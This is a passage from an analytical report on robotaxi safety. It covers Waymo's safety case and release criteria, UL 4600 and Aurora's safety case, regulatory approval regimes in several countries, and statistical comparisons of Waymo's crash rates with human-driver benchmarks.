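The pass mark is also open to criticism because a group's total score can hide one scenario that the software always fails. Waymo replies that other methods examine single events. This branch is therefore only as strong as the branches that cover those methods. It also doesn't cover broken sensors or conflicts that the Waymo car starts, and Favarò and colleagues consider its evidence weaker for the most severe crashes.

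People who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that the system is safe. To counter this, Waymo assigns the writing to safety experts who did not develop or run the tests. The owners of each test then check its description for accuracy, and another reviewer looks for bias. All of them work at Waymo. Favarò and colleagues concede that the quality of the argument does not imply the quality of the driving system.

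### What UL 4600 and Aurora add

The best-known standard for such documents is UL 4600, which the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories produced with Edge Case Research, a company Koopman co-founded. According to Webb, Smith and colleagues (2020) in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations*, the standard requires the developer to state safety goals, argue that the vehicle meets them and support the arguments with evidence. It lists topics that every case must address, but leaves the technology and the design method to the developer.

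UL 4600 also requires safety performance indicators, which are used to check whether the claims still hold once the vehicle is in service. The assessor must be independent of the development team, but not necessarily of the company. The standard sets no maximum crash rate or minimum number of test miles. A developer that conforms has made a complete argument, but someone still has to judge whether it is right.

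Aurora, an American company that develops driverless trucks, published the outline of its safety case in 2021. Its main claim is that its vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Five claims support it:

- The vehicle drives safely when everything works ("proficient").
- It stays safe when something breaks ("fail-safe").
- The company finds and fixes safety problems ("continuously improving").
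- The vehicle copes with foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events ("resilient").
- The company itself deserves trust ("trustworthy").

Aurora draws its safety case as a tree, using goal structuring notation. Each claim branches into narrower ones until every branch ends in a piece of evidence. The public version includes the claims but not the evidence.

Aurora organised its tree around what could go wrong, which makes overlooked hazards easier to spot. Waymo organised its case around test methods, so it is easier to see when a test has not been justified. Waymo writes its arguments in plain-language tables so that staff can easily use and maintain them. Critics of tree diagrams think that a neat tree encourages people to believe what it contains. Favarò and colleagues accept that their tables could have the same effect, and added the entries for limitations and rejected alternatives to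 counter it.

### Waymo's twelve release criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists the twelve criteria Waymo uses to decide whether a release is ready. The criteria fall roughly into three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety | Hazards from faults, inadequate design and foreseeable misuse |
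| Engineering | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack would be and how much harm it could do |
| Engineering | Verification and validation | Whether the system passes the tests attached to its written requirements |
| Driving | Collision avoidance testing | Performance against NIEON in emergencies that others start |
| Driving | Predicted collision risk | Expected crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers |
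| Driving | Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded cars and slow driving |
| Driving | Rules of the road | Compliance with traffic law |
| Driving | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Driving | High-severity assessment | Scenarios that could cause serious injury |
| Known problems | Conservative severity estimates | Software bugs, rated by the worst harm they could plausibly cause |
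| Known problems | Risk management | Remaining risks above "very low", each with a deadline |
| Known problems | Field safety | Whether staff can detect new dangers in service and act on them |

Several of these criteria concern the company's work more than the car's driving. Reviewers assessing system safety, for example, check that engineers have finished every planned analysis and carried out the resulting safety measures. They also rate how thorough the work was, because a finished analysis can still be wrong.

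Predicted collision risk is the measure closest to what the public would ask about. To estimate it, analysts combine real collisions and near misses from testing and earlier service with simulations of what would have happened if a test driver had not intervened. They then calculate a crash rate for each level of severity and compare it with a human benchmark.

Suppose 20 million relevant miles include one real serious-injury crash and two simulated ones. The predicted rate is 0.15 per million miles, below the human rate of about 0.21 implied by Waymo's figures. But with only three events, the 95% upper limit is 7.75 / 20, or about 0.39 per million miles, nearly twice the human rate. Waymo's reviewers therefore also consider how much confidence the comparison deserves, whether the release improves on earlier ones in ways engineers can trace to particular changes, and how the car behaves in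 specific kinds of encounter. They may count miles from earlier releases if the old software's behaviour is still relevant, so the result depends partly on who judges relevance.

The high-severity assessment covers scenarios that could badly injure someone, whether or not they have happened. Reviewers examine how many of the foreseeable scenarios the tests include, how often new ones turn up, and how the software performs in them, both when it starts the conflict and when it has to respond. They estimate the discovery rate using a version of the Good–Turing reasoning described earlier. If a fleet has encountered 12 kinds of dangerous scenario exactly once each in 60 million miles, it should encounter a new kind about 0.2 times per million miles, or about every nine days at 4 million miles a week. A falling discovery rate is reassuring only if engineers keep looking as hard as before and the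 cars stay on similar roads.

A car can avoid many collisions by stopping whenever it is unsure, so the criterion for impeded progress limits how often it may do that. Favarò and colleagues distinguish a stop, from which the car can recover, from a stranding, after which someone has to retrieve it. Reviewers compare the rates of both with targets and consider delays to other vehicles, stops near fast roads, and any crashes the stops might cause.

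The acceptable rate of strandings depends on the size of the fleet. At one stranding every 50,000 miles, a pilot fleet driving 2,000 miles a day would have one about every 25 days, which causes little trouble. A fleet driving 4 million miles a week would have 80 a week. Even a low average rate doesn't rule out many cars failing at once. In Wuhan, roughly a hundred cars were stranded in one evening. The average would be the same if those strandings were spread over a year, so a developer needs a separate limit on how many cars can fail together.

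### Who decides, and who can stop a release

According to Waymo's *Safe to Deploy*, the company applies the review before it enters a new service area, introduces a new vehicle model or releases a software update that affects safety. Three levels of staff take part.

1. Each test method has an owner, who proposes targets, writes a report on the release and presents it.
2. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and recommends whether to approve the release.
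3. The Safety Board makes the decision. Webb and colleagues describe it as a group of executives from the safety, engineering and product teams.

The board also approves the targets before each evaluation begins, which makes it harder to lower one after a bad result. When it approves a release, it usually sets limits. It can cap the fleet's total mileage, allow more miles in one city than another, exclude a condition such as dense fog, or have the software installed on only a few cars at first. A developer would need these limits to follow the staged schedule worked out earlier. After the release, the field safety team watches for new dangers, which can lead to a partial or complete suspension of the service.

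It is less clear what happens when a release misses a target. In 2023, Favarò and colleagues wrote that a missed target would delay approval. The 2025 paper describes a looser process in which no criterion outranks the others and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked whole deployments in the past. The board combines the results by judgment because nobody can yet add such different risks into one number. Executives could therefore let a good crash prediction offset a poor result on another criterion. The owners and the committee can advise against a release, but neither has a veto in the structure that Favarò and colleagues describe.

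The 2025 paper also leaves out the targets. Its high-severity criterion, for instance, has an "X" in place of a percentage. Favarò and colleagues argue that the industry and regulators should first agree on what to measure. Without the targets, outsiders can't check at launch whether the release met them, by how much, or whether the board excused a failure. They can judge whether the criteria are sensible and, much later, whether the cars crashed less than human drivers.

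In 2022, Kusano and colleagues reported that Waymo's software had to match or beat NIEON in every group of scenarios to pass the NIEON test. In the 2025 description of the test, the minimum passing score varies between groups. Waymo may have raised the standard for pedestrians, lowered it for something else, or only changed how it describes the test. It could clear this up by publishing the target and the result for each criterion, which would reveal very little about how the software works.

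### How other companies decide

Other companies also rely on judgment, as Waymo does. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) spent about an hour interviewing each of nine people involved in developing and testing automated driving at nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium. Participants could correct their transcripts, and the researchers then grouped the answers into themes without fixing the categories in advance.

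One study found that companies decide when testing is sufficient by combining requirements, performance measures, benchmarks and engineering judgment, with no universal threshold. One participant described releasing software in phases with mileage targets. Another compared results with requirements the team had set before testing. Two relied partly on experience when it was unclear whether they had enough evidence, and two said time and resources affected how much they tested.

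Together, those last two answers are worrying. Without a threshold for ending testing, developers may stop because the launch date has arrived. Targets set in advance give some protection if someone is willing to postpone the launch when the software misses them.

The participants knew of no generally effective way to decide when a system is safe enough overall, or to make a safety argument for learned components. One already used a structured safety case and still found it hard to decide whether the system was safe enough overall. Another said that comparison with human driving sets a higher standard than the minimum set by certification tests.

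The study is too small to show how common any of these practices is. Song and colleagues recruited seven of the nine participants through convenience sampling, mainly people they already knew or had worked with. None was based in the United States, and four had worked on automated driving for only two to four years. The researchers also had to rely on what participants told them, and did not watch a release decision or inspect test records.

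### Who has to give permission

A company that has concluded its vehicles are safe enough to run without a human driver may still need to persuade a government. Authorities differ in what information they ask for and when they ask for it.

| Place | Who must be convinced | Of what | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, vehicles | Department of Motor Vehicles | Testing is complete and the risk is not unreasonable | Before each stage and before specified changes |
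| California, passenger service | Public Utilities Commission | The company can carry passengers safely | Before the service opens |
| United States, federal | Nobody in advance, because the manufacturer certifies the vehicle | The vehicle meets equipment standards | The regulator investigates afterwards |
| Britain | The transport secretary | The vehicle can drive itself safely and legally | Before authorisation, with checks in use |
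| European Union | A national approval authority | The design, tests and safety management are adequate | Before the vehicle type enters service |
| China | City authorities, and national ministries for some models | The vehicle performed well enough in the previous stage | Before each stage |

California has the most detailed American rules, which its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) updated in April 2026. A company must test first with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply for commercial deployment. Each testing phase requires 50,000 test miles for ordinary cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

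The law firm Sidley, in *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), points out that California is the only state to require a set number of test miles. The minimum is 50,000 miles, which twenty test cars could cover in about six weeks. If they had no crashes over that distance, the 95% upper confidence limit on their crash rate would still be 60 per million miles, about 20 times the Michigan rate for human drivers. The minimum therefore does little more than keep out companies that have barely tested.

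The safety case is potentially a much harder test. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a "comprehensive description" of one, with evidence on faults, inadequate design, AI, cybersecurity and operations. Driverless applicants must also report the previous year's collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles. The company certifies that its own tests have satisfied it that the vehicles are safe, and the department may ask outside experts to examine the case. (The application fee is $3,275, which will not buy much expert time.)

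Testing must also convince the department that the system poses no "unreasonable risk" before officials can grant a permit, according to the law firm Covington in *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The rules do not define the term, so officials have wide discretion.

A robotaxi company also needs permission from the Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the passenger service. The commission created permits for driverless passenger service in 2020 and required applicants to submit a passenger safety plan. Covington notes that the new DMV rules left the commission's requirements unchanged.

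The federal government asks for much less in advance. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal standards, which mostly concern equipment and do not include a driving test for an ADS. For nearly a decade, NHTSA has encouraged developers to publish safety self-assessments, but it does not approve them. Companies have tended to submit general descriptions of their products.

Federal rules for automated vehicles may change. In July 2026 the Trump administration was working on requirements for how these vehicles behave on the road (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). It has also proposed removing the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars (Law360, *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*). A bill introduced that same July would set national standards to keep driverless cars from obstructing emergency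 services (ABC7 San Francisco, *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis*, 2026).

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a vehicle to have government authorisation before anyone may use it as self-driving. A company must take legal responsibility for how the vehicle drives, and a licensed operator must oversee journeys that have no responsible person on board. In late 2026 the government was still completing the safety principles it will use for authorisation, so the full system was not yet operating. The Act also allows permits for passenger services, but a service that resembles a taxi needs the consent of the local taxi licensing authority.

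In the European Union, a manufacturer applies to a national authority for type approval, which covers every vehicle built to the same design. Under the 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles, the authority reviews the design documents, audits the company's safety management and requires tests. When the regulation took effect, it allowed at most 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. Type approval does not determine where the vehicles may drive. Germany, for example, requires a separate approval for each operating area.

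United Nations regulations provide a common basis for approving vehicles in Europe, Japan and many other countries, but not in the United States. The UN rule on automated lane keeping covers Level 3 systems on motorways, and UN experts have been drafting broader rules for driverless vehicles. Favarò and colleagues describe a UN proposal under which an auditor would examine whether a developer's simulation tools are credible, which would address one of the main weaknesses of testing in simulation.

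Chinese cities usually issue permits in small steps. In Beijing, companies moved the safety operator from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, then to the back seat, and finally out of the car. City permits allow driverless cars to be tried without waiting for a national law, but they are easy to stop, as the freeze after the Wuhan failure showed. National ministries began a separate pilot programme for Level 3 and Level 4 production models in 2023.

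### How permits shape the roadmap

California does not let a company skip driverless testing, however good its supervised record is, so the legal sequence has become part of the roadmap. The state barred heavy driverless trucks until 2026, so companies developed them in states such as Texas. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Autonomous Truck Testing Moves Ahead in California as Teamsters Challenge Rules* that California had issued its first heavy-truck testing permits by August, with Aurora and Kodiak among the recipients. A truck developer can count up to 400,000 miles from other states towards each 500,000-mile requirement. The Teamsters union has sued to overturn the truck rules, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*, so a company planning a California route still faces legal uncertainty.

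Permits also affect the size of each later step. Covington lists seven kinds of change that require a modified permit, such as a different level of automation or new days of operation. For an ordinary car, each application needs an updated safety case and 25,000 more test miles. Twenty cars could drive those miles in three weeks, so the paperwork and the state's review will probably take longer than the driving.

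This gives a company a reason to apply for several changes at once, such as freeways, night driving and fog. If the cars then crash more often, engineers will have trouble telling which change was responsible. A company can avoid this problem by getting the broad permit but introducing the changes one at a time. Its own review should decide how quickly to expand within the permit's limits.

California's new rules also let the DMV restrict a fleet's size, locations, speeds or the weather it operates in without closing the service. In November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). A developer should therefore plan for each road type to close separately and know in advance what its cars will do if one closes.

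### Self-certification or independent assessment

Waymo proposed in 2021 that federal regulation should begin with developers certifying their own safety cases. There are good arguments for this. A developer understands its system better than any regulator does, and its software may change several times while an official is reviewing one version. Companies also face consequences for a false certificate, including recalls and lawsuits.

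Self-certification works reasonably well for brakes because the federal standard specifies a test. NHTSA can buy a car and repeat the test to check the manufacturer's claim. It cannot check a safety case this way, because "no unreasonable risk" is a judgment based on evidence that the company holds. If the company is wrong, NHTSA may learn of it only from a crash. Even with equipment standards, the check can come late, as it did with the Cybercab.

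An independent assessor has less reason than the company to want the human driver removed. That could be very valuable if, as in Bishop and colleagues' example, most of the remaining risk comes from doubt about the safety argument itself. The assessor would have to examine the company's practice as well as its documents, since Uber's rules for test operators looked sound on paper.

Independent assessment has limits. Song and colleagues' interviews suggest that there is no agreed threshold for an assessor to apply, so the assessing company's judgment would partly replace the developer's. An assessor whom the developer chooses and pays may also be lenient. Some companies objected to California's use of outside experts because they worried about their secrets, and the DMV replied that contracts would protect confidential material.

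The case for outside assessment is strongest when a company first removes the driver or starts driving on a very different kind of road, because it has little driverless experience there that could reveal a mistake. Repeating the full review for every software update would be impractical, so for routine updates an assessor could instead check that the company set its targets in advance and that the release met them. The assessor would need the numbers that Waymo leaves out of its publications, but Waymo could supply them in confidence.

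Congress may decide how much of this states can demand. According to Sidley, the SELF-DRIVE Act, pending in May 2026, would stop states from restricting an ADS if its manufacturer has developed a safety case. If the safety case only has to exist, a state that found it unconvincing might still be unable to keep the car off its roads.

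## Comparing crashes in driverless service with human driving

Once a company removes the human supervisor, its crash count includes crashes that a supervisor would have prevented. Small choices about what to count can double or halve the result of a comparison with human driving.

### Counting the same thing on both sides

The comparison has to use crash rates, because a growing fleet has more crashes even if it drives better. *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* (Enrico, 2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles County rose from 69 in 2024 to 219 in 2025, with another 186 in 2026 by early October. Its crash rate fell from 57 per million miles in 2023 to under six in 2026.

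The human crash rate should count crashed vehicles, not crashes, because a robotaxi company counts every crash that one of its cars is in. American police recorded 5.93 million crashes involving 10.53 million vehicles in 2022, when Americans drove 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes, or 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would look almost 80% more dangerous if it were compared with the first rate instead of the second.

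Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes and well over half of property-damage-only crashes are not reported to police, whereas robotaxi companies have to report nearly everything. Analysts can account for this by comparing only crashes that are hard to hide, as Waymo does for serious injuries and airbag deployments, or by raising the human figure to include unreported crashes, as Waymo does for injuries of any severity. If 32% of injury crashes are unreported, this adjustment divides the police count by 0.68, which raises the human benchmark by 47%.

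Where cars drive affects the comparison as much as how crashes are reported. Suppose human drivers have six injury crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do 20% of their driving downtown. Their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet does 80% of its driving downtown and has four injury crashes per million miles. Human drivers with the same mix of streets would have 5.2, so the fleet's rate is 23% lower than theirs, even though it is 43% higher than the overall human average. To adjust for location, Waymo starts with police and mileage records for the counties where it operates, removes freeways, and weights each small area by how much its cars drive there.

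Finally, the count includes crashes regardless of fault. In June 2026, a speeding SUV in Scottsdale, Arizona, crossed two lanes and hit the back of a Waymo waiting at a red light, seriously injuring the SUV's driver. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces the company's federal report. Such crashes belong in the count because the human benchmark also includes blameless drivers. If companies could exclude crashes they considered someone else's fault, they would also exclude some that their cars had provoked.

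### The federal crash reports

Most American studies get their robotaxi crash data from reports filed under NHTSA's Standing General Order. Since 2021 the order has required companies to report crashes in which automation was active within 30 seconds of impact. NHTSA wanted to find defects, so at first it required companies to report any contact that caused or allegedly caused damage, however slight. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's velocity changed by 1 mph or more.

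NHTSA relaxed its crash-reporting order in June 2025. A company must now report a crash without injuries only if the damage exceeds $1,000, if no other vehicle was involved, or if its own car struck something. A light bump from behind may therefore go unreported, while an equally light bump that the robotaxi caused must still be reported. No database of human crashes uses these criteria, so Waymo stopped comparing its total number of reported crashes with a human benchmark. The change should also cause a drop in federal reports in mid-2025 that does not reflect better driving. It hardly affects crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which companies must still report.

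*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) measured several other problems with using the reports for research, across all operators. Only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159. Damage can't explain the gap, because the automated vehicle is usually the stationary one. Companies tow a car that can no longer drive itself, even if only a sensor is broken. Companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from these descriptions and found that at least 18% of the descriptions of crashes with an airbag deployment omitted it, although the company had recorded it elsewhere on the form.

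The largest omission is mileage, which the order does not require. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) describes the general danger of treating evidence collected for one purpose as support for a stronger claim. A list of crashes is useful for finding defects, but without mileage it cannot show how often crashes happen.

Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues' *RAVE Checklist* (2024) offers guidance on these problems. Its fifteen recommendations cover a study's validity, its transparency and the interpretation of its results. For example, it recommends that analysts match the human and automated data on both crashes and exposure, and choose the assumption less favourable to the automated vehicle when they cannot settle a question. It also advises caution in inferring rates of severe crashes from rates of mild ones, because the causes often differ.

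One recommendation is to report crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system improves from 750,000 miles per crash to a million, and another from 250,000 to 500,000. Both gain 250,000 miles per crash, but the first system's crash rate falls by 25% and the second's by 50%.

The group included people from universities, insurers, Waymo and Cruise. The lead author works at Waymo, so there is reason to check how Waymo applies the recommendations, though they would make it harder for a company to overstate how safe its cars are. A study can follow all fifteen recommendations and still have a poor benchmark if no good data exist.

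### Waymo's record through June 2026

Waymo's researchers published the current method in the peer-reviewed paper *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Over 56.7 million miles, they found significantly fewer injury crashes, airbag deployments and serious-injury crashes than expected from the human benchmarks. None of the eleven crash types they examined was significantly more common. Waymo has since applied the same method to a much longer record.

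By the end of June 2026, Waymo's record covered 271.3 million rider-only miles. Compared with human drivers over the same distance, its cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death, 82% fewer with any injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle.

| City | Miles (millions) | Serious-injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo / human | Reduction in injury crashes |
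|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.01 / 0.10 | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.02 / 0.39 | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.00 / 0.15 | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.00 / 0.17 | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.00 / 0.22 | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% |

Waymo's injury rate ranges only from 0.52 to 0.86 across cities, while the human benchmark varies more than threefold. The difference between the 90% reduction in San Francisco and the 65% reduction in Los Angeles therefore comes more from the benchmarks than from how Waymo's cars drive. If the San Francisco benchmark is too high, the 90% figure is too high as well.

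The results by type of crash are more revealing about how the cars drive.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles meeting at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
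| Following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Rear-end crashes make up about a sixth of human drivers' crashes but nearly half of Waymo's. Most of Waymo's seem to happen because someone else runs into the robotaxi. In Jang's data on all operators, human-driven vehicles in rear-end crashes were as likely to strike as to be struck, as one would expect. Automated vehicles struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck.

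A car has only limited control over whether it is hit from behind, so a smaller reduction in these crashes is to be expected. But a robotaxi that brakes abruptly for no visible reason will be hit more often. Jang found no sign of this, since automated vehicles were not stationary unusually often when they were rear-ended. This is weak evidence, because a car that has just braked hard is usually still moving when it is hit. A better test would compare how sharply robotaxis and human-driven cars were slowing in the seconds before impact.

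### How wrong the benchmark would have to be

The headline figure of 95% is based on only three serious-injury crashes for Waymo, compared with about 57 that human drivers would have had over the same distance at the benchmark rate of 0.21 per million miles. Waymo's percentages for individual cities imply that one of its crashes was in Phoenix and two were in San Francisco.

A confidence interval for a small count comes from the Poisson distribution used earlier for clean records. The upper limit is the expected number at which three or fewer crashes would occur only 2.5% of the time, which is 8.77. The lower limit is the number at which three or more would occur only 2.5% of the time, 0.62. Comparing each with the 57 expected crashes gives the range of reductions:

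1 − 8.77 / 57 = 85%

1 − 0.62 / 57 = 99%

This range doesn't account for error in the benchmark. But the benchmark would have to be 57 / 8.77, or 6.5, times too high for Waymo's upper limit to reach the human rate. It would have to be more than three times too high to overturn the weaker claim that Waymo has at most half as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers.

Undercounting of Waymo's crashes could also distort the result. Waymo requests a police report only if its own federal filing rated the crash as serious or fatal, then counts the crash if police recorded a death or an incapacitating injury. A crash that Waymo rated as moderate would not be counted even if police considered it serious, while the human benchmark has no such filter. Waymo also leaves a crash as "unknown" if it has not obtained the police report in time.

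The Scottsdale crash may be an example. Waymo's published reductions imply that its total of serious-injury crashes stayed at three between the end of March 2026 and the end of June, although its report for June described the SUV driver's injuries as serious. Perhaps police rated them lower, or their report had not arrived. Counting this crash would raise the total to four and lower the reduction from 95% to 93%. Chance could explain the difference from human driving only if Waymo had missed at least about 40 serious-injury crashes.

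### Insurance claims and outside studies

Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Swiss Re, which insures insurance companies, worked with Waymo to compare liability claims that other people made against Waymo and against human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property damage claims than human drivers and no injury claims. A later study covered 25 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims. People seldom claim against a driver who was clearly not responsible, so claims miss some crashes that Waymo's count includes and are closer to a measure of harm for which the robotaxi might be liable.

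*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the most useful independent study, and comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund. The researchers used federal crash reports from July 2021 to December 2024, and removed duplicates, incidents off public roads, events that were not crashes and cases where a human was driving. For each of the remaining 736, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to police if the vehicle had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%, and counted every "maybe" against the automated vehicles.

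Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, very close to Waymo's own figure. Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though chance could explain this difference.

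Results for individual cities and types of road user were less clear. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles, but 35% in San Francisco. Waymo had only 25 crashes in San Francisco, so the true reduction there could be anywhere from about 4% to 58%. In Austin the rates were about equal, but Waymo had only two crashes. Waymo had slightly more crashes with cyclists per mile than human drivers did, but only three in total. Its later total of nine cyclist injury crashes, where human drivers would have had 65, is much stronger evidence.

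San Francisco is an example of how much the choice of benchmark matters. Without its correction for unreported injuries, Waymo's benchmark there should be roughly comparable to the IIHS one.

| City | Human injury crashes per million miles, Waymo's benchmark without correction | IIHS benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Los Angeles | 1.69 | 1.75 |
| Austin | 2.21 | 1.44 |
| San Francisco | 4.56 | 1.28 |

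Waymo's human-driver benchmarks for Phoenix and Los Angeles almost match those calculated separately by Teoh and colleagues, but its San Francisco benchmark is 3.6 times higher than theirs. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including surrounding places such as Oakland, while Waymo weighted its benchmark towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's figure is probably more accurate for the dense city centre, but it strongly affects the overall comparison because San Francisco accounts for more than half of the 57 serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers.

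If Waymo's benchmark for serious injuries in San Francisco is also 3.6 times too high, the expected total falls from 57 crashes to about 34. Three crashes are still 91% fewer than that, so the lower benchmark would reduce Waymo's advantage but not eliminate it.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo wrote the main study, chose the method and supplied the mileage. But the crash counts come from public federal filings, and Waymo publishes the data others need to repeat the analysis. The independent IIHS study reached a similar result for injuries, although it also relied on Waymo's mileage, and two of its authors had worked with Waymo staff on the RAVE checklist. The reduction in serious injuries would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its mileage more than sixfold.

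A more serious gap is that Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has driven too few freeway miles for a useful result. In the IIHS data, 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes happened on interstates and freeways. The 95% figure is therefore not evidence about freeway driving, where speeds are higher and a stationary car is much more dangerous.

The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, which makes it a low standard. A rough correction doesn't require knowing how many miles sober people drive. In the RAND figures, alcohol accounts for 41% of fatal crashes. If sober driving would have prevented the same share of serious-injury crashes, which is a generous assumption, human drivers would have had about 34 instead of 57. Also applying the lower San Francisco benchmark reduces this to about 20. Waymo's three would then be an 85%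 reduction, and at least 56% after allowing for chance. An attentive driver who is never tired might do better still, but this correction largely answers the objection that the benchmark is too low.

Limiting the comparison to newer cars changes the result only slightly. Swiss Re found that Waymo's reduction in injury claims was 92% compared with all cars and 90% compared with cars from the 2018 to 2021 model years.

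Waymo's total also combines many versions of its software, so good results from older versions could mask a bad new one. Comparing successive data releases provides a partial check. Waymo (2026) reported 707 fewer injury crashes through March 2026, an 82% reduction, which implies about 862 expected crashes and 155 actual ones. By June the totals were about 1,024 and 183. In those three months, human drivers would have had about 162 injury crashes and Waymo had about 28, a reduction of around 83%. The latest software therefore seems to have been about as safe as the average of its predecessors. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports 13 airbag crashes against 78 expected in Phoenix and San Francisco by the end of 2024, a reduction of 83% that has barely changed since. However, a quarter can include several software versions, and these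 totals would not reveal a bad one that ran for a week.

Driverless cars sometimes crash with nobody inside, which lowers their injury figures regardless of how well they drive. In the IIHS study's driverless crashes, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Jang estimates that empty vehicles explain about 42% of the difference in how often automated and human crashes cause injury. Waymo's best reply is that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did.

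Robotaxis also add traffic when they drive empty. If Waymo's cars everywhere are empty for 47.9% of their miles, as they were in California in the third quarter, its 0.67 injury crashes per million miles would become about 1.3 per million miles with a passenger aboard, and the reduction compared with ordinary human driving would be about 66% instead of 82%. The 66% figure is fairer for someone who takes a robotaxi instead of driving their own car, though a human taxi driver also spends much of the day without a passenger.

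The comparison leaves out some harms. If a robotaxi stops oddly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, Waymo excludes the crash because police records don't include vehicles that weren't hit. This treats robotaxis and human drivers alike, but it would hide a problem if robotaxis cause such crashes more often. A robotaxi that blocks a fire engine may also do serious harm without a crash. A company needs to count these events separately, and a low injury rate should not excuse them.

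### What the record can say about deaths

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in the federal reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024. Human drivers would have been in about 1.1 fatal crashes over the 50 million driverless miles Waymo drove in that period, so a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of having none.

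At least two crashes involving driverless Waymos killed people in 2025.

- In January, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several vehicles that were waiting at a light, including an empty Waymo. A person in another vehicle died.
- In September, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of a Waymo. Another vehicle then struck the motorcyclist, who died.

Neither death suggests that the Waymo drove badly, but a count that ignores fault should include both. Waymo's three serious-injury crashes include any fatal ones, so at most three of the crashes it had classified by June 2026 were fatal.

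In the IIHS data, human drivers were in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets. This is higher than the national death rate used earlier, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each car. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's true total is two, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have had a total that low about 6% of the time. If the true total is three, the probability rises to 15%.

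The deaths so far therefore suggest that Waymo is safer but don't prove it. The sharp fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely, since the two often have the same causes on city streets, but it doesn't rule out a rare fault that kills several people at once. The count will also keep changing. In July 2026, after Waymo's data ended, a car in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, swerved into oncoming traffic and hit a Waymo, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Woman critically injured in 2-car crash involving Waymo vehicle in Southern California* (2026).

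### What other operators publish

No comparable calculation exists for any other company. Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily releases its driverless mileage in the United States (Axios, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*, 2026). Tesla announces totals that may mix supervised and unsupervised miles. The federal order doesn't apply abroad, so the 390 million kilometres that Apollo Go reports have no matching list of crashes.

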